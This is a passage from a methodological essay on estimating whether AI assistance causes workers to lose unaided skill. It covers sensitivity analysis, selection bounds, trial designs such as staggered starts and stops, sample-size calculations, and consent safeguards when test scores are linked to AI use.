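If 30% of accepters and 20% of other workers fail an unaided test, the risk ratio RR is 1.5 and E is about 2.4. A confounder could explain this result if it were linked to both acceptance and failure by risk ratios of 2.4. A stronger link to one can make up for a weaker link to the other. In the earlier example of a thousand workers, weak workers were four times as common among accepters, so weak workers would only need to fail twice as often as strong ones to explain the result.

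Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, propose the robustness value for linear regression. It measures strength as the share of variation that a confounder explains, after accounting for the recorded characteristics. Let t be the estimate divided by its standard error, and df the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of cases minus the number of fitted coefficients. Then

f = |t| / √df

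RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

A confounder cannot reduce the estimate to zero if the shares of the remaining variation it explains in the treatment and in the outcome are both below the robustness value. This measure is useful for large logs because its formula divides the t-statistic by √df, the square root of the degrees of freedom. With ten million suggestions, an estimate 50 standard errors from zero would be highly significant, but its robustness value would be only 1.6%.

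A high robustness value can also be misleading. Suppose the 4-point gap comes from a firm with 500 accepters, of whom 200 are strong, and 500 other workers, of whom 300 are strong. Strong workers score 80 and weak ones 60, whether or not they accept suggestions. The robustness value is 18%, yet skill explains the whole gap. Because skill explains all the remaining variation in scores, it has to explain only 4% of the variation in acceptance to produce the gap. Cinelli and Hazlett recommend also reporting this second figure, which is the share of variation in the treatment that a confounder would have to explain to account for the whole estimate if it also explained all the remaining variation in the outcome.

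The imbalance in this firm looks very different on each scale:

| Measure | Link between skill and acceptance |
|---|---|
| Difference in the share of strong workers | 20 percentage points |
| Odds ratio, as in Rosenbaum's bounds | 2.25 |
| Risk ratio, as in the E-value | 1.5 |
| Share of variation, as in the robustness value | 4% |

### Extending the robustness value to machine learning

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend this approach to estimators such as double machine learning. Their formula for the size of the bias is

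|bias| = |ρ| × √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × S

R²_Y is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the confounder explains. R²_D measures how much the confounder adds to the model of the treatment, and its exact definition depends on the effect being estimated. The data determine the scale factor S. ρ is the correlation between the errors that omitting the confounder causes in the outcome and treatment models. For example, if the weakest and strongest workers accept many suggestions and average workers accept few, skill can predict both acceptance and performance without causing much bias. Analysts usually set ρ to 1, the worst case.

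This formula depends on averages, whereas Rosenbaum's bounds depend on the most extreme person. Suppose one worker in a thousand has a 95% chance of accepting, perhaps because of an insistent manager, and everyone else has a 50% chance. That worker's odds of accepting are 19 times everyone else's, but knowing who has the insistent manager raises the average odds by only 1.6%.

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues studied whether eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace savings plan, increases people's financial assets. The raw gap was $19,559, or about $9,000 after adjustment. But firms offering these plans might differ in other ways, including how much they add to employees' contributions. Employers typically add at most 5% of salary, and the researchers used this figure to argue that such differences would explain about 4% of the remaining variation in assets. They assumed the differences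 would also explain about 3% of the remaining variation in eligibility. The bias could then be as large as $4,196, and the effect would still be positive. However, when they repeated the analysis by income group with a more flexible model, the range for the second-lowest quarter included slightly negative effects. Similarly, the average effect of accepting AI suggestions across all staff could withstand confounding that would overturn the estimate for one group.

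### Using recorded fields as benchmarks

When analysts have no such facts, they often use benchmarking, which means assuming that the hidden confounder is no stronger than a variable they recorded. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with simulated data based on a real analysis at the travel company Booking.com. The aim was to find out whether adding an extra, such as a taxi transfer, to an accommodation booking led customers to make more bookings later. Loyal customers might do both, and the data measured loyalty only indirectly.

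The estimated effect was 0.123 extra bookings over six months, with a robustness value of 5.4%. If loyalty were as strong a confounder as the recorded membership variables, the effect could be as low as 0.084, or 0.071 after allowing for sampling error. The data were simulated with a true effect of 0.070, so both lower figures are closer to the truth than the original estimate but still slightly too high.

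In the real analysis, which covered more than 20 million trips, using all the loyalty measures together as the benchmark made the lower bound on the effect negative. Booking.com's data scientists and subject experts judged such strong confounding implausible and concluded that the effect was positive. They may be right, but their conclusion depends on that judgement.

Cinelli and Hazlett give a good argument for the benchmark in their own example. They studied whether people injured in attacks on villages in Darfur became more favourable to peace. Within a village, the violence was mostly indiscriminate, except that attackers targeted women for sexual violence. Gender was therefore plausibly the strongest influence on who was harmed. A confounder as strong as gender would still leave 77% of the estimated effect, and one three times as strong would leave 32%.

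The same argument is hard to make for a coding log, because no field records the developer's intentions, which Jiang and colleagues think matter most. If an analyst benchmarks against length of service or editor version, the result may look robust only because that field is weak. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) also warns that earlier sensitivity methods can give wrong answers when recorded controls are correlated with the omitted variables, as past ratings are with skill.

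A well-chosen benchmark can still mislead if the analyst miscalculates its strength. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect and a hidden confounder exactly as strong as a recorded one. The regression estimated an effect of 0.5. An informal benchmark, which took the recorded variable's strength directly from the regression, suggested that adjusting for the hidden confounder would reduce the estimate to 0.31, while their corrected method gave the true value of zero.

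The corrected method still assumes that the hidden confounder is no stronger than the benchmark. In a bachelor's thesis, *Benchmarking the Unobserved*, Popdonchev (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails. In simulations with five equally strong recorded variables, the bound almost always contained the true bias while the hidden confounder was weak. It did so less than 95% of the time once the confounder reached about 80% of the recorded variables' strength, and only half the time at 94%. Meanwhile, all the usual summary statistics became more reassuring, so an analyst would have had no warning that the bound was failing.

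### Bounds that assume nothing about selection

Analysts can also find the range of effects that fits the data without any assumption about who accepts, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski. In the thousand-worker example, the 500 accepters average 64 and the other 500 average 76, on a test scored from 0 to 100. If everyone accepted, the first 500 would still average 64, but the others could average anything from 0 to 100. The overall mean would therefore be between 32 and 82. If nobody accepted, it would be between 38 and 88 by the same reasoning. The ATE is then between

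32 − 88 = −56 and 82 − 38 = 44

This range always includes zero, and a larger log would not make it narrower. To learn more, the analyst has to add assumptions:

| Added assumption | Range for the ATE | How it could fail in an AI log |
|---|---|---|
| None | −56 to 44 | |
| All scores, including the unseen ones, are between 50 and 90 | −26 to 14 | People who have relied on AI for years may do worse alone than anyone tested so far |
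| Accepting never raises anyone's unaided score | −56 to 0 | Some people learn from the AI, as the Middlebury students did |
| Accepters would score no higher on average than the others if both groups accepted, or if neither did | −12 to 44 | Stronger staff may be keener users, as with Copilot CLI at Microsoft |
| Both of the previous two | −12 to 0 | Either could fail |

Under the fourth row's assumption, the effect is no worse than the raw gap of −12. If everyone accepted, the workers who currently don't accept would average at least 64, so the overall mean would be at least 64. If nobody accepted, it would be at most 76. But if the assumption is wrong, the bound can exclude the true effect. In the earlier example where strong workers accepted more often, accepters averaged 71 and the others 64, so the same reasoning would put the effect at 7 points or more, when it was actually −5.

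Randomly assigning access also narrows the range. In the earlier experiment in which half the workers had access to the AI, those without it averaged 70, which estimates how everyone would score without it. The 60% of workers who used it when they had access averaged 71. If the other 40% could have scored anything from 0 to 100 with it, the ATE is between −27.4 and 12.6. Like the LATE estimate, this calculation assumes that access affects performance only through use.

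Sensitivity analysis falls between these wide ranges and the single estimate that comes from assuming unconfoundedness. If the analyst assumes that hidden confounding shifts the thousand-worker estimate by at most 8 points, the range is −20 to −4. This range excludes the true effect, zero, because the actual bias was 12 points.

Missing outcomes create the same kind of uncertainty. Customers rated only about 15% of Taobao chats on a scale from 1 to 5, so without further assumptions the average over all chats could lie anywhere in a range 3.4 points wide. When fewer outcomes are missing, analysts can calculate Lee bounds by discarding the best or worst results from the group with less missing data until both groups have lost the same share. Larsen and Moghaddam, who lost 16.1% of their matched Java projects, found that Lee bounds supported their main result. They also calculated that if 8.9%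 of the control projects had used AI undetected, the estimated fall in structural flaws per thousand lines would be 7.4% instead of 6.7%.

### Selection into AI platforms

People who don't use an AI platform don't appear in its logs. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows how this distorts research on AI and employment. Economists use conversation logs to measure how exposed each occupation is to AI, then test whether employment falls in the more exposed ones. But computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude and only 3.4% of US jobs, while food preparation workers account for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs.

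Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's exposure score by its over-representation on the platform:

ψ = share of conversations / share of employment

For computer and mathematical occupations, ψ is about 9.4. They applied this correction to a published index based on Claude conversations and to one based on Microsoft Copilot:

| Estimated change for a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure | Original | Reweighted |
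|---|---|---|
| Employment after 2022, Claude-based index | −0.14 points | −0.01 points |
| Employment after 2022, Copilot | −0.19 points | −0.11 points |
| Projected job growth over ten years, Claude-based index | −0.70 points | −0.38 points |

They treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range. For the Claude-based index, this gives a fall in employment of 0.01 to 0.14 percentage points and a fall in projected growth of 0.38 to 0.70 points.

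These ranges are much narrower than Manski's because they rest on a strong assumption. Reweighting corrects for which occupations use the platform, but not for which tasks people in each occupation bring to it. Yin and Ogut assume that this second kind of selection biases the estimate in the same direction as the first. If it doesn't, the true value could lie outside the range. No representative data on workers' tasks exist to check this assumption. The second kind of selection may not be small, since reweighting removed only about half of the variation in the employment estimates between successive releases of Claude data. The ranges also don't account for other differences between occupations that affect employment.

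A firm could make a similar correction if its log entries come mostly from engineers and rarely from sales staff. But it would still have to assume that the few salespeople who use the AI resemble those who don't.

### Comparing a human, an AI and both together

Bounds can be more informative when an experiment limits what is unknown. In the Dane County bail trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues wanted to compare the errors of the judge alone, the judge with the tool's recommendation, and the tool alone. An error means either not requiring cash bail from someone who then offends, or requiring it from someone who would not have offended without it. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody sees what the person would have done without it, so the error rate is unknown even for the judge alone.

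The difference between the judge with and without the tool can still be estimated. Suppose chance divides 200 cases equally between the two conditions:

| | Released, then offended | Released, did not offend |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 15 | 60 |
| Judge with the tool | 12 | 62 |

Let N be the number in each group who would not offend if released. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge alone makes 15 + (N − 60) errors, and the judge with the tool makes 12 + (N − 62), which is about 5 fewer errors whatever N is. In the real trial, the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

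For the tool alone, N does not cancel completely, because the tool never made the decisions. In 9.4% of the cases the judge decided without seeing the tool's recommendation, the judge required bail and the tool recommended release. Following the tool might have corrected an error in all of these cases or introduced one in all of them, so the difference in error rates could fall anywhere in a range 18.8 percentage points wide. The range narrows when cases where the judge saw the recommendation are included, because this kind of disagreement was rarer among them.

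The bounds were still narrow enough to show that the tool alone made significantly more errors than the judge did with or without its help in predicting who would miss a court date or commit a violent crime. It too often recommended bail for people who would have done neither. A large language model available at the time also did worse than the judge.

These results require no assumption about hidden confounders because the researchers randomised when the judge saw the recommendation. They do assume that the recommendation affects the arrested person only through the judge's decision. The same method works on ordinary logs only if the recorded characteristics account for who saw the AI's advice, so hidden confounders could again bias the estimate.

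### Whether these tools help

Cinelli and Hazlett argue that sensitivity analysis improves debates about observational studies. Critics have to argue that a possible confounder is strong enough to matter, not just name it, and the study's defenders have to explain why a confounder that strong is unlikely. They also argue that it lets researchers publish imperfect studies without hiding their weaknesses. When they checked three leading political science journals for 2017, only four of the 64 papers that made causal claims without a randomised experiment included a formal sensitivity analysis. Bach and colleagues report that the method helped data scientists at Booking.com explain the limits of their estimates to managers.

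The objection to these tools is that an analyst who cannot show that skill is balanced between accepters and others may be just as unable to show that the imbalance is under 20 points. A robustness value might then make a doubtful result look more precise than it is. Popdonchev recommends that analysts either defend their benchmark explicitly or use knowledge of the subject to set the confounder's strength. Cinelli and Hazlett reject any universal threshold and say that even a robustness value of 15% may not be reassuring in a poorly controlled study.

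This objection is strongest when an analyst uses the tools to certify a result, because the tools are more reliable for rejecting one. If an ordinary imbalance in skill could produce a 4-point gap, the gap is poor evidence of deskilling, whatever the true imbalance is. The tools can also sometimes rule out an explanation. If AI users finish a task 30 minutes faster than other workers, and the strongest staff are only 20 minutes faster than the weakest when working alone, skill cannot explain the whole gap. This rarely works for claims about deskilling, because the likely effects are too small. For those claims, the firm needs to know the actual imbalance, which it could estimate by testing accepters and other workers before either group had used the AI.

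## Logging and testing that would detect skill loss

A firm that controls its own AI tool can decide at random who sees the AI's suggestions, record those decisions, and test people without the AI on dates that neither they nor their managers choose. It then doesn't have to guess how strong a hidden confounder might be.

### What to record

Ordinary usage logs lack four records that would make them much more useful:

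| Record | Bias it addresses | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions the software generated but withheld | Crediting the AI with work people would have done anyway | Some tools produce nothing until a person asks |
| The probability of showing each suggestion | Selection in who sees suggestions, and when | People still choose which ones to accept |
| The state of the task just before the suggestion | Differences in difficulty | The person's intentions are still unknown |
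| Scheduled samples of unaided work | Treating assisted performance as skill | A change in scores has no clear cause without a comparison group |

Wang and Baiocchi point out that a tool can run silently, logging its recommendation even when the person doesn't see it. Suppose people's work matches the AI's suggestion 75% of the time when they see it and 60% when they don't. If seeing a suggestion never turns anyone against it, showing suggestions changes 15% of decisions. If showing them also raises the average score by 3 points, and does so only by changing decisions, the average gain on the changed decisions is 3 / 0.15 = 20 points. This doesn't work for a chatbot, because its answer depends on a prompt that the person may never write, so the firm has to randomise access instead.

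The probability of showing a suggestion matters because software often shows suggestions more often on some tasks than on others. If it shows them on 90% of routine tasks and 50% of difficult ones, a raw comparison of cases with and without suggestions makes the AI look too good, because the cases with suggestions are easier on average. If the log records the probabilities, an analyst can weight each case by one over the probability of what happened (the suggestion being shown or withheld) and doesn't need to estimate a propensity score. The probability must stay above zero and below one for each type of task, or overlap fails and some tasks have no cases to compare.

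The software should save the state of the task before the suggestion appears, because variables measured later, such as how much code the person writes by hand, may be mediators of the effect of accepting it.

The software should choose the dates for the unaided samples, since people who choose for themselves may work alone only on easy tasks. Fan recommends supervised tests on the same topics as the person's usual work. Frequent testing need not require many examiners, since Fan cites research in which language models scored open-ended tests reliably with as few as 14 questions.

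### Why randomising each suggestion is not enough

If the software randomly shows or hides each suggestion with equal probability, every user has the AI's help about half the time. The trial therefore can't detect habits that form only with constant use.

Wang and Baiocchi illustrate this with a model of automation bias, in which people follow the AI more readily the more they have used it. Let Z be 1 if a person sees the AI's recommendation and 0 if not, and let S measure their past exposure. The probability that their decision agrees with the recommendation is

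q₀ + β_Z Z_t + β_S S_t Z_t

where S₁ = 0 and, in later periods,

S_t = ρS_{t−1} + (1 − ρ)Z_{t−1}

Here q₀ is the rate at which people agree with the recommendation without seeing it, β_Z is the immediate increase from seeing it, β_S is the extra increase from habit, and ρ sets how slowly the habit changes.

Take q₀ = 0.6, β_Z = 0.1, β_S = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, with yes-or-no decisions and an AI that is right 90% of the time. By the earlier formula 2μ − 1, each 10-point rise in agreement adds 8 points to accuracy. The expected gains over unaided work are:

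| Period | S if always assisted | Average S in the coin-toss trial | Gain if always assisted | Gain in the coin-toss trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 points | 8 points |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16 points | 12 points |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 20 points | 14 points |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 22 points | 15 points |

The trial's overall estimate is about 12 points. Constant assistance would add 16.5 points on average, and 22 by the fourth period.

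The coin-toss trial can also overestimate a tool's benefit. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of alert fatigue, people follow the AI less after seeing it make mistakes. People in the trial see fewer mistakes than constant users would, so they follow the AI more, which inflates the estimated benefit if the tool is right more than half the time.

Responses can also change abruptly as a tool's advice appears in more cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models a judge who ignores a risk score unless it appears in more than a certain share of cases, perhaps because the judge wants to treat all cases consistently. If that share is 60% and a trial shows the score in half of cases, the trial will find no effect, even if the judge would always follow the score when it appeared in every case. In the Dane County bail trial, one judge saw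 the tool's recommendation only for even-numbered cases. A test found no sign that earlier cases affected later ones, but the researchers acknowledged that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

Economists studying job programmes handle a similar problem by randomly varying the share of jobseekers who get help in each labour market, then randomly choosing who gets it. A firm could likewise randomly assign workers to see suggestions on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their tasks, and test whether the effect of suggestions depends on that share.

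Tossing a coin to decide whether to show each suggestion is particularly unsuitable for detecting deskilling. The automation-bias model assumes that AI use leaves unaided performance unchanged. If AI use erodes skill, the trial will overstate the AI's benefit, as Budzyń and colleagues warned about colonoscopy trials. Almost nobody in the trial will have the history of suggestions needed to measure the loss, either. By the 20th suggestion, the chance that someone has seen all 19 earlier ones is about one in 500,000.

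### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge design creates those histories deliberately. Some people always have the AI, some never do, and the rest start or stop at randomly assigned times. With four quarters and 1,000 workers, their formula for the group sizes gives:

| Group | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assisted | AI | AI | AI | AI | 149 |
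| Never assisted | – | – | – | – | 178 |
| Start in Q2 | – | AI | AI | AI | 120 |
| Start in Q3 | – | – | AI | AI | 127 |
| Start in Q4 | – | – | – | AI | 145 |
| Stop in Q2 | AI | – | – | – | 85 |
| Stop in Q3 | AI | AI | – | – | 91 |
| Stop in Q4 | AI | AI | AI | – | 105 |

These sizes approximately minimise the worst-case error across all four of the effects defined earlier. For any quarter t after the first, let A be the mean score of everyone who has had the AI in every quarter so far, and N the mean of everyone who has never had it. "Start" and "Stop" are the means of the people who start or stop in that quarter. The estimators are:

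| Effect | Estimator |
|---|---|
| Global | A − N |
| Immediate | Start − N |
| Habituation | A − Start |
| Skilling | Stop − N |

In Q3, for example, N covers 323 workers, because the 145 people due to start in Q4 have not yet used the AI. If the 91 people who stop in Q3 average 58 and those 323 average 66, the estimated skilling effect is −8. Both groups work without the AI in the same quarter, so a harder mix of tasks that winter would affect them equally, a safeguard the Polish colonoscopy study lacked.

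The design could also show whether people recover. Those who stop in Q2 work unaided for the rest of the year, so the firm can compare them with the never-assisted group again in Q3 and Q4. A gap that closes within weeks would suggest a temporary habit, such as waiting for the AI's prompt, more than a lasting loss of skill.

The double wedge needs a larger sample. In Q4, only 327 of the 1,000 workers contribute to the estimate of the global effect, whereas all 1,000 would in a trial that simply gave half of them the AI. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, the double wedge estimated the global effect with lower overall error than the coin-toss trial only when the sample exceeded about 3,678 people for a β_S of 0.05, 833 for 0.1, and 175 for 0.2. A small firm that only wants the global effect may do better with the coin toss, despite its bias, but the coin toss offers no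 straightforward way to estimate the skilling effect.

The firm can store each worker's schedule with their user ID and have the software switch the AI on and off accordingly. If colleagues pass AI drafts to one another, the firm should give everyone in a team or office the same schedule.

### How many people a test needs

A firm that only wants to detect deskilling can use two groups. One has the AI for some months, the other doesn't, and both then take an unaided test. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the firm wants to detect a 3-point drop. With 5% significance and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, each group needs

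n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 3)² ≈ 175 people

The number depends heavily on the circumstances:

| Change to the basic case | People per group |
|---|---|
| None | 175 |
| A baseline test that has a correlation of 0.7 with the final one | 90 |
| The firm randomises whole teams of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' scores | 330 |
| Only 60% of the people with access use the AI | 485 |
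| The drop is 1 point instead of 3 | 1,570 |

The baseline test helps because it accounts for differences in skill that existed before the trial. But teammates share managers, deadlines and tasks, so ten people from one team provide less information than ten from different teams. Heilman and colleagues allowed for this by clustering their standard errors by manager.

Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, or 1 to 2 points here, and therefore for samples in the thousands. Effects are likely to appear smaller in everyday use than in short experiments, partly because people use AI in different ways.

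The double wedge would need about 1,320 workers to detect a 3-point skilling effect in Q4, compared with 350 in the two-group trial. The double wedge suits a large firm that also wants to know how the AI's benefits change over time, but the two-group trial is better if the only concern is deskilling.

### Combining a small experiment with a large log

An experiment with 350 people can estimate the average loss of skill, but it is too small to show who loses the most. The firm would need four times as many people, half of them new and half experienced, to detect a 3-point difference in loss between the two groups.

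A log can help if it includes unaided scores. Suppose a firm tests all 5,000 of its staff but randomises AI access for only 350. It then has confounded data on thousands of people and unconfounded data on a few hundred. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, use the experiment to correct the log:

1. Estimate the effect from the log with any method, such as an X-Learner. Call the result ω̂(x). Hidden confounding may make it wrong.
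2. For each person in the experiment, calculate G = Y/e if they had the AI and G = −Y/(1 − e) if they didn't, where e is the known probability of getting it. Among people with the same characteristics, G averages out to the true effect.
3. Fit a simple function, such as a straight line, to the differences G − ω̂(x). This estimates the correction, η̂(x).
4. Add the two together: τ̂(x) = ω̂(x) + η̂(x).

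Suppose we estimate from the log that AI use lowers unaided scores by 12 points for new staff, 9 for staff with four years' service and 7 for those with eight. The experiment covers only the first four years, and the losses measured in it are 3 points for new staff and 2 for those with four years. The corrections to the log estimates are therefore +9 and +7. Extending a straight line through them gives a correction of +5 at eight years, which reduces the estimated loss there from 7 points to 2.

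The last figure assumes that the confounding keeps shrinking at the same rate. If the correction stayed at +7 after four years, the true loss at eight years would be zero. Assuming that the confounding follows a straight line is weaker than assuming no hidden confounding, which is the special case where the line is zero everywhere. However, the experiment cannot test the straight-line assumption for staff it didn't include.

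Kallus and colleagues tested the method on data from a Tennessee experiment on class size. They created confounding by removing the higher-scoring half of pupils in small classes from most of the data. Their corrected estimates were consistently more accurate than estimates from either the confounded or the unconfounded data alone.

But the correction method can do badly when the experiment is small. In *Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials Leveraging External Data*, Karlsson, De Bartolomeis and colleagues (2025) simulated a trial with 250 people. The method's typical error was 0.71 to 0.77, while predicting the average effect for everyone gave an error of 0.31. One reason may be that G is very noisy. With e = 0.5, a worker who scores 70 gets a G of +140 with the AI or −140 without it, even if the true effect is only a few points.

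Karlsson and colleagues propose the QR-Learner, which uses the log more cautiously. It trains its outcome models on both the log and the trial, then calculates pseudo-outcomes like the DR-Learner's only for people in the trial. Because the trial's assignment probabilities are known, mistakes that the log introduces into the outcome models average out. With 10,000 outside records, the QR-Learner had an error of 0.19, compared with 0.27 for a trial-only DR-Learner, when the records were comparable and unconfounded. When they weren't, the errors were 0.27 and 0.32. In a separate simulation, adding 1,000 outside records raised the chance of detecting a real difference between people by about 10 to 20 percentage points. But on the Tennessee data, the QR-Learner beat the trial-only learner for rural schools and not for urban ones.

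A log can also make the average effect more precise. Jung and Yang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, use it partly to correct for chance differences between the people in the trial and the wider population:

estimate = trial estimate + ω × (mean predicted effect in the log − mean predicted effect in the trial)

The weight ω is between 0 and 1, and the predictions come from the log. Suppose the predicted effects are −6 points for new staff and −2 for experienced staff. New staff are half the workforce but happen to be 60% of the trial, so the mean prediction is −4 for the workforce and −4.4 for the trial. With ω = 1, this 0.4-point difference changes a trial estimate of −3.2 to −2.8. If confounding makes every prediction 5 points too low, the error cancels because it affects both means equally. But the trial must be a random sample of the workforce,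 or the analyst must reweight the log correctly. Volunteers for an AI-free trial probably wouldn't be a random sample.

*Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the log's estimate more weight if it helps to predict held-out parts of the experiment. In LaLonde's job-training data, the outside control group earned $21,600 on average and the experiment's controls earned $4,600. The method gave the outside data almost no weight until the analysts adjusted for recorded characteristics, after which the average weight was 0.77. The method protects against large biases more than small ones. In a 350-person experiment, the estimate from a held-out fifth has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a log estimate that is off by 2 points could easily receive substantial weight.

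A meta-learner is most useful once the firm has randomised access to AI suggestions and collected unaided scores. The firm can then use it to look for the kinds of staff who lose the most skill, and check the result on held-out people with the method of Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues.

### When everyone already uses the AI

Many firms can no longer run these trials easily, because taking the AI away would disrupt work, and some staff, like METR's developers, might refuse to take part.

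A test of unaided performance may take only an hour, so staff needn't lose the AI for long. A hospital that doesn't want to risk missing a growth could test doctors on recorded examinations, although this would not show how well they steer the camera. Short tests can't provide a comparison with people who have never used AI, and once all current staff have used it for years, no experiment on them can either.

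A firm can still ask a random half of its experienced staff to work without AI one day a week, then test everyone after six months. This would show how much skill regular practice preserves or restores, but not how much people have already lost. New recruits offer a cleaner comparison because the firm can delay access for a random half of them, but such a trial mostly shows whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill, rather than whether they lose one they already have.

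Firms can also test for skill loss when they introduce a new feature. The feature's marginal effect on skill can be important, although Heilman and colleagues object that testing a new feature measures only its marginal benefit. If a firm is moving from code suggestions to agents that complete whole tasks, it could randomize when each team gets the agent and test everyone's skills just before the last team gets it. A 12-week rollout could detect only the skill loss that occurs within 12 weeks.

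In an encouragement design, the firm randomly sends some people reminders to use the AI, or changes their default settings, and nobody loses access. This design needs a large sample. If full use lowers skill by 3 points and the reminders raise use by 20 percentage points, the groups will differ by only 0.6 points, and the firm will need about 4,360 people in each. The design also assumes that the reminders affect skill only by changing AI use.

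For most firms, the most practical option is probably to vary the kind of help the AI gives. Fan proposes randomly assigning people to an AI that supplies answers, gives hints, comments on their attempts or evaluates them. There is some evidence that the kind of help matters. In the high-school mathematics trial in which an unrestricted chatbot lowered later exam scores, another group of students used a version that gave hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and their later exam scores showed no detectable loss. Randomizing the kind of help can't reveal the total effect of AI on skill, but it lets everyone keep the tool, and the result suggests what to change.

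### Consent and the use of test scores

After ChatGPT's release, students on the adaptive-learning platform that Fan cites spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised tests. An employer that let staff take skill tests at home could see the same misleading improvement.

Linking people's AI use to their test scores also creates a means of surveillance. Fan's proposed safeguards for students include meaningful consent, no academic penalty for opting out, and a limit on how long researchers keep the data. Researchers, rather than the teachers who give grades, would control the measurements, and nobody could use the classifications of students' AI use for high-stakes decisions about individuals. Equivalent safeguards for employees would keep individual results from managers and prevent refusing a test from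 affecting pay or promotion. Consent is harder to guarantee at work because staff may not believe they can safely refuse.

These protections also make the results more reliable. If people could lose their jobs over a low score, those who think they have lost skill have the most reason to avoid the test or cheat on it, and the firm will underestimate skill loss. The firm should therefore count refusals separately for each group in the trial.

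Strict confidentiality is difficult where poor unaided work could injure someone. A hospital can't reasonably ignore a test showing that a doctor misses most growths without the AI. It could run competence checks separately from the research, with published pass marks and retraining for those who fail. Group results are enough for the research itself. If they show that new staff lose the most skill, the employer can offer all new staff more unaided practice without showing managers anyone's score.
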